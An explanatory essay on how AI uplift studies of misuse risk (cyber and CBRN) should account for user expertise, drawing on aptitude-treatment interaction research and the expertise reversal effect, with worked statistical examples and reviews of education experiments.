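# Who gains more from AI assistance, novices or experts: aptitude-treatment interactions, the expertise reversal effect and studies of misuse

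## Why the user's expertise matters when measuring what AI adds

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers compare participants who have access to the system with participants who work without it. Many of these studies cover ordinary work such as programming, legal services or customer support. In others, researchers test how much a chatbot could help someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon, and AI developers and governments use those results when deciding whether to release a model and which protections it needs.

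Uplift is how much better people do on a task with AI access than comparable people do without it. A single figure for everyone who took part can hide differences between beginners and specialists. A chatbot that teaches the basics may help a beginner but offer little to a specialist who already knows them. The specialist could also gain more, if only the specialist can tell the good advice from the bad. Education researchers have studied a version of this problem since the 1950s, because the same teaching aid can help one kind of learner and hinder another.

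### Random assignment and the control arm

The simplest uplift study randomly assigns participants to two groups, called arms, one with AI access and one without (the control arm). People who choose to use AI tools tend to be more skilled or more motivated already, so comparing users with non-users would inflate the apparent effect, as an example in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) illustrates. Random assignment spreads skill and motivation evenly across the arms, at least on average and in a large enough sample. If the researchers treated the arms alike in everything else, a difference in results too large for chance to explain most likely comes from AI access.

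Participants in the control arm still have other tools. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (2024) defined human uplift evaluations as comparing what bad actors could do with advanced AI to what they could do with existing tools such as internet search. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, likewise count only what a model adds to public tools. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) It is hard to keep AI out of this baseline, because search engines now build it into their results and participants can open a commercial chatbot at home after a session. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, mentions both problems. If AI helps with the task, its use by the control arm makes the measured uplift too small.

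*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 researchers experienced in running these trials, calls "uplift" a misnomer because AI access can also make people worse at a task. An uplift of minus 5 percentage points means that the people with AI did worse than those without it.

Real attackers do not sign up for studies of misuse, so students, professionals and domain experts stand in for them. Paskov's team point out that these participants' motives and constraints differ from those of an actual adversary. Their skills may differ too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends starting with an explicit model of the risk, including who the actor is, and defining uplift accordingly.

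Gupta and colleagues interpreted developers' safety frameworks as focusing largely on non-experts, so they set both a minimum and a maximum level of training for participants. In the biological part of their study, participants needed at least one completed college-level course in a relevant life science. They could not have completed an undergraduate major or minor in biology, though they could have started one. This is a reasonable way to study non-experts, but it cannot show whether a trained biologist would have gained more or less from the model.

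### Why one average can mislead

Suppose AI access raises novices' success rate by 20 percentage points and experts' by 5. In a study with equal numbers of each, the average uplift is 12.5 points, which matches neither group. With nine novices for every expert, the average is 18.5 points, and with nine experts for every novice, it is 6.5. The same AI system would therefore appear more or less helpful depending on who was recruited. An average can even be near zero when some subgroups gain or lose substantially, which is why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises planning subgroup comparisons before collecting data.

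For someone worried about misuse, the breakdown also changes what there is to worry about. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, separate two effects. Capability uplift improves people's cyber skills, so that more of them can launch sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift increases the scale and speed of attacks. (They list the risks from autonomous AI systems separately, and there the user's own skill presumably matters less.)

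Their argument is based on cost. An expert can take months to find a software flaw that nobody has yet reported, and such costs have tended to limit complex attacks to well-resourced groups. If AI does part of the work, attacks become cheaper. People who couldn't afford them before may now be able to, and groups that already could can afford to attack more often. In its summary for general readers, Google DeepMind (2025) described the aim as finding where AI could make attacks "faster, cheaper, or easier". "Easier" is close to capability uplift and "faster" to throughput uplift, while "cheaper" could mean either.

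The distinction does not exactly match the one between novices and experts, since a competent attacker who uses AI to try something formerly out of reach has also gained capability. But the two groups call for different safeguards. If AI mostly brings newcomers up to the level of a competent attacker, the natural safeguard is to limit what newcomers can get from the model, for instance by having it refuse certain requests or by checking who is asking. Refusing to explain the basics does little to slow down people who already know them. Defenders must do more against those people, by repairing known weaknesses sooner and expecting more attempts.

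*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) is a study by the research organisation RAND for the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute). It recommends that AI developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and that company security teams keep patching known vulnerabilities and adapt to attackers who may become more persistent. How much effort should go to each depends on who gains what, which an average over all participants does not show.

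### Aptitude, treatment and interaction

Psychologists call this kind of difference an aptitude-treatment interaction, meaning that a treatment's effect differs between people with different levels of an aptitude. An aptitude is any characteristic that a person brings to a treatment and that may change its effect, including prior knowledge as well as natural talent. The treatment is whatever the researchers vary between the arms, here AI access. In uplift studies the aptitude of most interest is usually knowledge of the field or skill in it. Paskov and colleagues also heard a good deal about skill in using AI, which experts in a field may lack. An experienced virologist, for example, may never have used a chatbot. The psychologist Lee Cronbach called for a science of aptitude-treatment interactions in 1957, as he recalled in *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (1975), and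 later worked out many of its methods with Richard Snow.

In a hypothetical trial, researchers recruit novices and experts, randomly assign people within each group to work with or without AI, and record how many complete the task.

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 30% | +20 points |
| Experts | 60% | 65% | +5 points |

The interaction is the difference between the two uplifts:

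(30 − 10) − (65 − 60) = 20 − 5 = 15 percentage points.

Reading down the columns gives the same number. Experts lead novices by 50 points without AI and still lead by 35 with it, a difference of 15. So on this measure, saying that AI helps novices more is the same as saying that it narrows the gap between novices and experts.

Showing an interaction between AI assistance and expertise requires results for novices and experts, each with and without AI. *Treatment of Aptitude × Treatment Interactions* (Smith and Sechrest, 1991) gives an example from psychotherapy. A finding that one therapy beats another for depressed patients does not show an interaction until someone compares the same two therapies in a different group, such as anxious patients, and finds a larger or smaller difference. Similarly, a trial that admits only novices can establish that AI adds 20 points for them, which may be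 all a developer needs for a rule about non-experts, but it cannot show how much AI adds for experts. The RAND researchers compared novices with "technical participants", with and without AI, so they could test for an interaction between those two groups. But they were studying attackers less skilled than expert offensive cyber researchers, so their results would not show how much AI adds for experts of that standard.

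The table also leaves out speed, because it covers only success rates. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attackers, times the attempts each one makes, times the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose 50 expert attackers each make 10 attempts a year. At a 60% success rate they succeed 300 times, and a rise to 65% adds 25 successes. If AI also lets them make twice as many attempts, the total reaches 650. Most of that increase comes from the extra attempts, which is called throughput uplift. A trial that gave each participant one task and recorded only whether they finished it would miss this effect. A small number in the experts' row is therefore weak evidence that AI adds little to the danger from experts.

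### When the lines cross

In the table, AI helps both groups but by different amounts, which psychologists call an ordinal interaction. Suppose instead that the experts fall from 60% to 55% with AI, perhaps because they spend time on poor suggestions they would never have come up with themselves, while the novices' results stay as they are in the table.

| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
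| Novices | 10% | 30% | +20 points |
| Experts | 60% | 55% | −5 points |

The interaction grows to 20 − (−5) = 25 points, and it is now disordinal, meaning that the treatment helps one group and harms the other. On a graph of success against expertise, the line without AI rises from 10 for novices to 60 for experts, while the line with AI rises from 30 to 55. The lines therefore cross, and if both are straight, they do so four fifths of the way from the novices to the experts.

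An average is even more misleading here than before. With equal numbers of novices and experts, it is 7.5 points, which hides the harm to experts. With four experts for every novice, it is zero, and a reader who saw only that figure would conclude that the AI made no difference to anybody.

The practical meaning of a crossing depends on who decides whether the aid is used. A teacher who learns that an aid helps beginners and hurts advanced students can keep it from the advanced students. Attackers decide for themselves, so an expert who notices that the chatbot is getting in the way can close it and go back to a 60% success rate. A negative uplift in a trial therefore probably overstates how much AI would hold back experts outside the trial, but only if they notice the problem. In most trials, participants in the AI arm are also free to ignore the tool, so a negative result would suggest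 that at least some of them kept using it even though it hurt their performance.

Smith and Sechrest argue that an ordinal interaction is as dependable as a disordinal one, in which the lines cross, if both are statistically significant to the same degree. They add that an interaction may look ordinal only because of the range of people in the study. In the first table, the lines do not cross between the novices and the experts, but they are converging. If they continued straight, they would meet at a success rate of about 77%, beyond the experts by a third of the distance between the two groups. Past that point, AI would hinder people. A trial that recruited more skilled experts might therefore find a disordinal interaction with the same task and AI system.

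Testing only two levels of expertise cannot show whether the uplift changes steadily with expertise, and Smith and Sechrest warn against inferring a trend from a line drawn between two averages. The uplift could level off at 5 points for everyone above a certain standard. It could also rise again among the very best, if they found uses for the AI that merely competent people had not thought of. To find out, researchers would have to test more levels of expertise, and top experts are scarce and expensive to recruit.

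It would therefore be useful to predict the shape beforehand. Education researchers have spent nearly seventy years looking for interactions of this kind, and one they describe, the expertise reversal effect, closely resembles the second table. In this effect, an aid that helps people with little prior knowledge becomes useless or harmful as their knowledge grows. But an AI system that assists with an attack is a different sort of aid from a worked example in a mathematics lesson, and its user may not want to learn anything. Can we still use the education research to predict which pattern will occur?

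## What education research found about matching treatments to people

The search for aptitude-treatment interactions goes back to *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Cronbach's (1957) presidential address to the American Psychological Association. Cronbach argued that psychologists had divided into two camps. Experimental psychologists changed people's conditions and compared the averages. They treated differences between people in the same condition as error and tried to reduce them. Correlational psychologists, including the designers of aptitude tests, studied those differences, but they wanted everyone to receive the same treatment and regarded any variation in it as error. Because each camp ignored what the other studied, neither was likely to find an interaction between aptitude and treatment.

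The split mattered in practice. An experimenter advising a school would find the teaching method with the highest average result and give it to everyone. A tester would take the method as given and pick the students most likely to succeed with it. Cronbach thought both could go wrong. Students whom a college rejects still go somewhere, so the question for society is which treatment each person should get. A test helps to answer that only if it predicts who will do better with one method than with another. If method A beats method B by ten points at every level of aptitude, everyone should get A, and a test is no use for choosing between the methods, even if it predicts everyone's results very accurately.

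For this reason he doubted that general intelligence tests would help much. They predict success in almost every subject, and he expected the aptitudes that matter for matching to be quite unlike those psychologists already measured. He was wrong, since the best-supported interaction involves general ability.

### Writing an interaction as an equation

Researchers usually estimate an interaction with a regression, an equation that predicts each person's outcome from the treatment and the aptitude:

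Y = b0 + b1·T + b2·X + b3·T·X

Y is the outcome, such as a final test score. T is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for people in the control arm, and X is the aptitude score. Researchers estimate the other four numbers from the data:

- b0 is the predicted outcome for someone in the control arm with an aptitude score of zero.
- b1 is the effect of the treatment on someone with an aptitude score of zero.
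- b2 is the rise in the outcome for each extra point of aptitude in the control arm.
- b3 is the interaction, meaning the change in the treatment effect for each extra point of aptitude.

The treatment effect at a given aptitude is the prediction with T = 1 minus the prediction with T = 0. The terms b0 and b2·X cancel, which leaves b1 + b3·X.

Suppose a school compares a highly structured lesson (T = 1) with a looser one (T = 0), and X is each student's score, from 0 to 100, on a test taken before the lesson. The estimates are b0 = 20, b1 = 24, b2 = 0.6 and b3 = −0.4.

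| Score beforehand | Looser lesson | Structured lesson | Effect of structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 20 | 32 | 48 | 24 − 0.4 × 20 = +16 |
| X = 80 | 68 | 60 | 24 − 0.4 × 80 = −8 |

The effect falls to zero at X = 60, where the lines cross. Here b1 is the effect on a student who scored zero beforehand, and there may be no such student. Readers can easily mistake it for the average effect, but if the average score is 50, the effect on the average student is only 4 points.

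The hypothetical AI trial in which both groups gained fits the same equation. With X = 0 for novices and X = 1 for experts, b1 is 20 and b3 is −15, so novices gain 20 points and experts gain 5.

Cronbach's own example in 1957 was a study by Wolfgang Böhm in Vienna. Some children watched a sound film about a boy and his toy elephant at the zoo, while matched groups of the same age read the text of the soundtrack. Average comprehension was almost the same either way. But scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 on average with comprehension of the film and only 0.30 with comprehension of the text. If scores were equally spread out in the two groups, those correlations are also the slopes of the lines relating comprehension to test score, measured in standard deviations (a standard unit of how far scores spread around their average). A child one standard deviation above average on the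 mental test would then do about 0.47 standard deviations (0.77 − 0.30) better with the film than with the text, and a child equally far below average would do that much worse. Cronbach said nobody had yet explained why.

### What the handbook concluded

In their handbook, *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods* (1977), Cronbach and Richard Snow reviewed the studies that followed. Snow summarised their conclusions in *Research on Aptitudes* (1976), while the book was in press. They thought researchers had clearly established that these interactions exist. Some findings were plausible and some replicable, but few were well understood and none was ready for use in teaching. Snow described the typical study as a short experiment that varied a few features of a lesson. Such studies were too artificial to describe a real classroom and too loose to reveal what went on in a learner's mind. He and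 Cronbach wanted researchers to test a few of the most plausible interactions in long studies in real schools, and to use laboratory studies to analyse the mental processes involved.

General ability predicts how much people learn from almost any conventional teaching, with correlations between about 0.30 and 0.80, according to Snow's *Toward a Theory of Cognitive Aptitude for Learning from Instruction* (1986). Learning rises less steeply with ability when a teacher explains everything and controls each step than when students have to work out more for themselves. Less able learners therefore gain from structure, and Snow argued that abler ones do worse with it. SUNY Cortland's teaching summary, *Aptitude-Treatment Interaction*, calls this interaction between ability and structure the best supported one. In the regression, b3 is therefore negative when T = 1 stands for the more structured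 lesson.

A negative b3 means that structure helps less as scores rise, but not necessarily that it harms anyone. In the example above, structure hurts students who score over 60. If b1 were 45 instead of 24, with the same b3, structure would help every student, from 45 points at the bottom of the scale to 5 at the top. The claim that abler learners do worse with structure therefore needs evidence beyond a difference in slopes.

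In a dissertation on computer-based teaching, *Interaction of Cognitive Abilities with Availability of Behavioral Objectives*, Merrill gave some students only examples and gave others objectives, rules or both. Among students who had only examples, those with better reasoning ability answered test questions much faster. This relationship was significantly weaker in the other groups. Merrill concluded that supplying the objectives or rules reduced the need for reasoning ability. Such help partly replaces an ability that some learners lack, so it would narrow the gap between learners even if the more able ones lost nothing.

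### Findings that changed from one course to the next

In his 1975 progress report, Cronbach discussed George Domino's studies of personality, which found a promising interaction and then tested it again. Domino used two scales from a personality inventory, one to identify students who achieve most when they can work independently and the other to identify those who achieve most when they conform to clear demands. He first interviewed the instructors of every course that a group of college students had taken, and classified each course by whether it encouraged independence or conformity. Independent students had better grades in courses that encouraged independence, and conforming students had better grades in the more structured ones.

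This was weak evidence, because students may choose courses that suit them and instructors grade differently. Domino (1970), in *Interactive Effects of Achievement Orientation and Teaching Style on Academic Achievement*, therefore ran an experiment with 100 students who had extreme scores on the two scales. One instructor taught four sections of introductory psychology, two in a style that demanded conformity and two in a style that encouraged independence. Domino randomly divided each type of student between the styles, and again students did best when the teaching matched their orientation. Using one instructor removes some alternative explanations. But choosing extreme scorers makes an interaction easier to find, and the experiment provides little evidence about the many students in the middle.

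Cronbach reported that Lewis Goldberg then looked for the same interaction in two college courses and found it in only one. Cronbach also discussed a study by James Majasan that suggests one reason results might differ between courses. Majasan found that psychology students tended to achieve more when their beliefs about the subject resembled their instructor's, so a belief that helped a student in one course could be a handicap in another.

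Snow described two further attempts in more detail. In the first, by Peterson, one teacher taught a two-week unit to 94 students in four high school classes. Peterson varied how much structure the teacher provided and how much the students participated. Her results roughly matched Domino's. Independent students did best with little structure and little participation, and conforming students did best when the teacher provided the structure.

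Neither general ability nor anxiety alone changed the effect of the teaching, but the combination of the two did. The table shows how students with each combination performed in the class with little structure and little participation, compared with the other three classes.

| | Low anxiety | High anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Lower ability | Much worse | Much better |
| Higher ability | Much better | Much worse |

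Among calm students, the less able ones needed more from the teacher and the abler ones did well without it, which is the usual pattern. Among anxious students the pattern reversed, so a researcher who had measured only ability would have found no interaction.

This may also be partly due to chance differences among the four classes. Each combination of structure and participation had only one class, so anything else peculiar to that class would look like an effect of the teaching. Preacher and Sterba (2019), in *Aptitude-by-Treatment Interactions in Research on Educational Interventions*, note that most educational interventions have this grouped structure. Peterson also measured 166 students in seven other classes whose teachers taught in their usual way, and only some of those classes fitted her predictions.

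In the second study, Porteus followed 56 private school students through a year of economics and educational philosophy. The same teacher taught a teacher-centred and a student-centred section of each course. The combined effect of ability and anxiety appeared again in both courses. In economics it was strongest on the first test and weakened somewhat after that, but in educational philosophy it was absent on the first test and strongest on the final essay.

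Snow thought the teacher had changed the treatment along the way. The teacher felt obliged not to let students fail, so he began to lead more of the discussion in the student-centred sections and gave extra evening help in economics. Economics was also harder from the start, while the other course became difficult more gradually. This account is believable, but Snow admitted that it was impressionistic, and he put it together after seeing the results.

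### Interactions within interactions

By 1975 such results had made Cronbach much less hopeful than he had been in 1957. One of his reasons is easiest to see in the regression. Let Z stand for anxiety. The treatment effect is no longer b1 + b3·X but

b1 + b3·X + b4·Z + b5·X·Z

and the change in the effect for each point of ability is b3 + b5·Z. If b5 is large enough, that change can be positive for calm students and negative for anxious ones, which is what Peterson found for the less structured class. The subject, the teacher or the time of year could alter b5 in turn. Each new characteristic doubles the number of possible terms in the treatment effect, so five characteristics give 32 terms and ten give 1,024. No study of ordinary size could estimate them all. Cronbach called this a "hall of mirrors that extends to infinity".

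His other reason was that findings go out of date. People and institutions change, so a relationship may no longer hold by the time researchers have mapped the conditions it depends on. He gave the example of research on child-rearing, in which the differences between social classes found in the 1950s were often the reverse of those found in the 1930s.

Cronbach's hall of mirrors means that no study can rule out every further interaction, but those interactions may be small. Even if he is right on both counts, a past interaction can still help predict a new one if anxiety, subject and teacher change the size of the effect only a little and don't change its direction. Peterson's result suggests that this won't always be so, but it is one result from four classes.

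Another, simpler explanation for the inconsistent findings is that many of them were false positives. *How Not to Fool Ourselves About Heterogeneity of Treatment Effects* (von Hippel and Schuetze, 2025) reviews attempts to replicate published results. In four large replication projects in psychology, economics and social science, about one in five interactions replicated, compared with half of the average effects. A review of clinical trials found 117 claims that a treatment worked differently in some subgroup. Researchers had tried to replicate only five of these claims, and none of the five replicated. These figures come mostly from outside education, but they are consistent with Cronbach's complaint that similar studies gave inconsistent results. Small samples produce many false interactions (a later section covers the sample sizes needed).

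The two explanations call for different remedies. If hidden conditions determined whether the effects appeared, researchers need to study those conditions. If most of the effects were chance, they need larger studies and should believe fewer subgroup findings. Von Hippel and Schuetze cite evidence against hidden conditions from a review of 68 meta-analyses of replication studies in psychology, which found little sign that effects varied with time, situation or participants. But replication teams try to keep the procedure the same and teachers do not, as the Porteus study shows, so I expect more real variation in classrooms than that review found.

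von Hippel and Schuetze also advise researchers not to go looking for subgroup effects when a treatment has no effect on average. That is awkward, because two lines that cross in the middle produce exactly this result, as they did in Böhm's study if his interaction is real. A researcher who finds such a pattern after the fact should trust it less than one who predicted it from a known mechanism.

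Cronbach still saw a place for prediction, but he wanted researchers to treat a generalization as a working hypothesis and check it against local conditions each time they used it. *Looking back 35 years to learn about* (AJ and DN, 2011), a post on the blog of the research company Empirical Education, drew a similar lesson. It argued for quicker studies, since any finding may soon be out of date when technology changes fast, and for building generalizations from a record of the conditions that strengthen or weaken an effect.

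I think the argument rules out assuming that an interaction found in one setting holds in another without checking, but old findings can still help researchers decide which interaction to look for and in which direction. This caveat is more serious for misuse of AI than for teaching, because a school can try a method on its own students before adopting it, while researchers who study attackers have to test volunteers instead, using an AI model that developers may replace within months.

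### Why learning styles failed and prior knowledge did better

The best-known attempt to match teaching to people is the theory of learning styles. In its common form, it holds that some people are visual learners and others verbal learners, and that each group learns more from teaching that matches its style. Harold Pashler and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Learning Styles* (2008), first describing what a convincing study would look like. Researchers would sort students by style, randomly assign the students of each style to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same test. The results would have to cross over, meaning that the best method for one style is not the best for another.

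Suppose that visual learners score 70 with diagrams and 60 with text, while verbal learners score 80 with diagrams and 75 with text. Diagrams add 10 points for one group and 5 for the other, so there is an interaction. But both groups do better with diagrams, so a teacher has no reason to sort them. The results would support matching lessons to learning styles only if the verbal learners scored higher with text than with diagrams.

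Pashler's team found very few studies that used this design, and several of those contradicted the theory. They concluded that there was no adequate evidence to justify building learning styles into teaching. People do have preferences about how they receive information, but research had not shown that matching teaching to those preferences helps.

Their demand for a crossover suits the claim they were testing, because advocates of learning styles say that different people need different methods. It would be too strict for a question about uplift, where the size of each group's gain matters even if AI helps both. Snow similarly argued that a more expensive teaching method may be worth giving only to the students who gain most from it, even when everyone gains something.

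Prior knowledge has worked better than style as an aptitude, probably in part because researchers can test people on the material itself. Many measures of style instead ask what people prefer, which can be a poor guide to what works. In Peterson's study, able and anxious students said they most liked the class with little structure and little participation, while able and calm students preferred the class with plenty of both. Each group performed worst in the kind of class it liked best. The interactions in these ratings were not statistically significant, so this is only a hint that assigning teaching by preference could hurt performance.

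Prior knowledge also gives a more definite prediction than a student's preferences do. If a lesson explains a step that a student cannot yet do, the explanation may allow the student to finish. A student who already knows the step gets little from the explanation and still has to spend time reading it. A teacher who knows that a student prefers pictures still can't tell which step the student is missing. The best format often depends on the material and is the same for everybody. For example, nearly anyone would rather learn the shape of a coastline from a map than from a paragraph.

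The handbook's main pattern concerned general ability, though, which is different from knowledge of a subject. A bright student may know no chemistry. Applying the pattern to novices and experts assumes that knowledge of a field reduces the need for help much as general ability does. That is plausible, but it needs separate evidence. Comparing novices with experts provides only some of it, because expertise isn't assigned at random and the experts may also be older, more motivated or better at reasoning. But researchers can change people's knowledge, unlike a supposedly fixed learning style, so they can teach novices until they become competent and see whether the same aid stops helping them.

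## How guidance that helps novices can hinder experts

In the late 1990s, Slava Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and John Sweller began training novices in technical trades until they became competent, checking during the training whether the same teaching aid still helped. Explanations that helped the trainees at first held them back after further training, an early demonstration of the expertise reversal effect. In *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (2007), Kalyuga reviewed the group's experiments and about twenty more studies, and explained the results with cognitive load theory, an account of learning based on the limits of human memory.

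### Working memory, schemas and guidance

Working memory, which holds what a person is consciously thinking about, can hold only a few unfamiliar items at once, and only briefly. Long-term memory has no practical limit, and people organise what they know there into schemas, structures that group many details together. A schema takes up the space of a single item in working memory, so knowledge lets a person hold more in mind at once. The Chartered College of Teaching's overview for teachers, *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*, gives the example of 25 × 25 × 4, which is much easier for someone who already knows that 25 × 4 is 100.

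Schemas also help people decide what to do next. An electrician looking at a wiring diagram recognises the type of circuit and knows which part to check first. A beginner has to try one thing after another while remembering what has already failed. This search takes up much of their working memory, so beginners can struggle through a problem and still learn little from it.

Guidance can substitute for the schema a beginner lacks. If a note on a circuit diagram explains what happens when a switch closes, the beginner can follow the current without guessing. That leaves room in working memory for learning how such circuits work.

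The electrician already knows what the switch does, so when she reads the same note, she has to check that it agrees with what she knows. This takes working memory she could have used for something new. Kalyuga expects redundant material to cause the most trouble when people cannot avoid it, and a note in the middle of a diagram is hard to skip.

Experts find it even harder to match guidance to what they already know when the two differ. The Chartered College of Teaching overview describes an experiment by Oksa and colleagues in which people read extracts from Shakespeare, either as plain text or with a modern translation and explanatory notes after each line. Novices learned more with the notes. Shakespeare experts did better with the plain text, and those who had the notes rated the reading as more demanding and kept checking the notes against their own interpretations.

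This account makes two claims, and a reversal requires both. The first is that people with the right schemas no longer need the guidance, which would reduce its benefit to zero. The second is that reading unneeded guidance hinders them, which would make the effect negative. Merrill's experiment with rules and objectives supports only the first claim.

Cognitive load theorists distinguish intrinsic load, the effort that the material itself demands, from extraneous load, the effort that people spend on anything else. Reading an explanation can be intrinsic load for a beginner, who needs it to learn the material, and extraneous load for an expert, who already knows it. A beginner with no explanation also carries extraneous load, because they have to search for a solution. According to Kalyuga, people learn best when they rely on their own schemas for the familiar parts of a task and get guidance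 only for the rest.

### Training the same people from novice upwards

Kalyuga's group chose narrow tasks, such as reading one type of wiring diagram, so that trainees could improve noticeably within several weeks. The researchers first compared two ways of presenting the material to beginners. They then gave everyone the same intensive training and repeated the comparison, usually with somewhat harder material. In the 1998 study, one version had explanatory text embedded in the wiring diagrams and the other had only the diagrams.

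The studies used different tests, so Kalyuga converted the results to a common unit, the effect size:

effect size = (average score with the aid − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose people who had the text average 75 on a test, people who had only the diagram average 70, and the standard deviation is 10. The effect size is then +0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with the text does better than about 69% of people without it. At an effect size of +1.89, that figure is about 97%. A negative effect size means people did better without the aid.

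The table shows the effect sizes that Kalyuga reported for this series of experiments, with the number of people in each comparison in brackets.

| Comparison | Beginners | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Text in wiring diagrams against diagrams alone (1998), fault-finding test | +1.89 (17) | −0.88 (30) |
| The same, operation and troubleshooting test | +1.67 (17) | −0.44 (30) |
| Narrated animated diagrams against diagrams alone (2000) | +1.18 (30) | −0.62 (38) |
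| Worked examples against problem solving, programs for relay circuits (2001) | +0.90 (24) | +0.23 (24) |
| Worked examples against problem solving, switching equations (2001) | −0.26 (24) | −0.75 (24) |
| Worked examples against exploration, switching equations (2001) | +0.69 (17) | −0.33 (17) |

A worked example is a problem with its full solution written out. In the exploration condition, trainees used an interactive on-screen template to design circuits, then wrote the equations for those circuits.

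The effect fell in all six rows, and in four of them it changed from positive to negative. The trainees in the second comparison of worked examples with problem solving already knew something about the subject, which may be why the examples didn't help them even at the start. Trainees' ratings of difficulty also fitted the theory, since after training they found the wiring diagrams easier without the text.

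These samples are very small, though. For two groups of equal size, the standard error of an effect size d is roughly √(4/N + d²/2N), where N is the total number of people, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of d. For the trained apprentices who studied worked examples or explored, d is −0.33 and N is 17, so the interval runs from about −1.3 to +0.6. The examples could have hindered these apprentices substantially or helped them. In their abstract, Kalyuga and colleagues claimed only that the advantage of worked examples had disappeared. The interval for the wiring diagrams is about −1.6 to −0.1, which is better evidence of harm. The interval for the narrated diagrams just reaches zero, although Kalyuga and colleagues reported that the group with diagrams alone outperformed the group with narration.

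The same people may not have taken part throughout. Kalyuga described the design as training the same sample from novice level upwards, but in the first two studies the later comparison included more people than the earlier one. At least 13 of the 30 people in the later wiring-diagram comparison were not in the earlier one, although they may have been in another arm of the study. The comparison of worked examples with exploration had 17 people both times.

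Making the material harder at each stage probably did not cause the reversal. Harder material should make people need more guidance, so it would tend to hide any decline in the benefit of guidance.

Two later experiments address some of these doubts. Leahy and Sweller taught primary school pupils to read temperature graphs and compared studying written instructions with imagining the steps. Imagining a procedure is difficult for someone who does not yet know it. On the more complex material, the effect of studying rather than imagining was +0.97 at first. Two weeks later, when the same 30 pupils knew the task better, the effect was −0.79.

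The other experiment, *The expertise reversal effect* (Rey and Buchwald, 2011), assigned expertise at random. All 104 participants reported no experience of gradient descent, a method for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Some received instruction that made them relative experts, and others remained novices. Within each group, some then saw animations with explanatory text and others saw the animations alone. The text raised novices' scores on tests of memory and of applying the ideas to new problems, but lowered experts' scores. Random assignment removes the main objection to comparing people who already differ in knowledge, but the session lasted only about 30 minutes, so the experts were experts only relative to the novices.

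### When the material is too hard, or the basics are missing

Experts can still need an aid if the material is difficult enough. In *Optimizing cognitive load for learning from computer-based science simulations* (Lee and colleagues, 2006), 257 middle-school students used a simulation of the ideal gas law, which relates the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas. All the students saw these quantities as words and numbers, and some also saw icons, such as a burner for temperature and weights for pressure. The researchers varied the display's complexity by splitting it across two screens or putting everything on one.

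Kalyuga reported that the reversal appeared only when students had to consider two of the three quantities at a time. In that case, icons had an effect of +1.60 for the 64 students with less prior knowledge and −1.39 for the 63 with more. When students had to consider all three quantities at once, the icons helped both groups, presumably because the task overloaded even the more knowledgeable students, who then benefited from icons they could have done without on an easier task.

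So it matters how much a person knows relative to what the task demands, and the same student can be an expert on one screen and a novice on the next. If this is right, it makes little sense to ask at what level of expertise an aid starts to hurt without specifying the task. The pattern also depended on the material in a later study of icons, *Expertise reversal for iconic representations in science visualizations* (Plass and Homer, 2009), which gave 186 middle and high school students narrated lessons on two chemistry topics. On the first day, students with more prior knowledge learned more. A three-way interaction involving prior knowledge, the sort of complication that had discouraged Cronbach, appeared only on the second day, when the topic was gas laws.

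Some novices may also know too little to use the help. Seufert gave students at three levels of prior knowledge scientific text and pictures, with or without help in connecting the two. Students at the lowest level lacked the subject's basic concepts and could not use the help. Those at the middle level gained a great deal from direct help (+1.32), while the most knowledgeable did slightly worse with it (−0.15, not statistically significant).

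Kalyuga counted the middle group as the novices and left the lowest group out of the comparison. This is defensible, since people cannot learn from an explanation whose terms they do not understand. But comparing only the lowest and highest groups would have shown little benefit for either. If Seufert's result is typical, the benefit of guidance rises and then falls as knowledge grows, so people with intermediate knowledge gain the most.

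In many other experiments, an aid lost some or all of its value for experts but did no harm. Shapiro's interactive overviews of a text about animals and ecology had an effect of +1.17 for novices and +0.38 for people who knew the subject. In a study by Ollerenshaw and colleagues, an animated simulation of a pump helped students with little knowledge much more than plain text did (+0.62), but made no difference to the others (0.00). According to the Chartered College of Teaching overview, the effect may not reverse fully in practice, especially when novices and experts are close in expertise.

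### What the studies show together

Roughly five in six of the effect sizes for experts in Kalyuga's table are negative. This consistent direction is more persuasive than any single result, since many of the effects are too uncertain to be strong evidence on their own. For instance, Calisir and Gurel found an effect of −0.90 for knowledgeable readers of one kind of hypertext, but with only 10 people in the comparison, it was not statistically significant.

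Part of the pattern could come from how Kalyuga arranged the table. For each comparison, Kalyuga ordered the two methods so that the novices' effect was positive. (The apprentices who already knew something about switching equations are an exception.) Even if the methods made no difference, this ordering would make every chance difference among novices look like a benefit. It would not make the experts' effects negative, because those would still fall on either side of zero. The selection of studies is a more serious worry. Kalyuga set out to review findings associated with the expertise reversal effect, and researchers who looked for an interaction and found none may not have published, or may have published their results under a different term.

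A larger and more recent analysis found a similar pattern. Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025) combined 60 studies with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants in a meta-analysis, a statistical average across studies. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a summary for teachers and the source of the figures here, gives the effect of more support over less as +0.505 for students with little prior knowledge and −0.428 for students with a lot. The interaction is the difference between them:

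0.505 − (−0.428) = 0.933 standard deviations.

That interaction is large and, on average, disordinal, but it is only about a third the size of the 2.77 drop on the fault-finding test in the wiring-diagram study. The early experiments may have produced unusually large effects because their training closely matched the tests, or because small samples often give extreme results.

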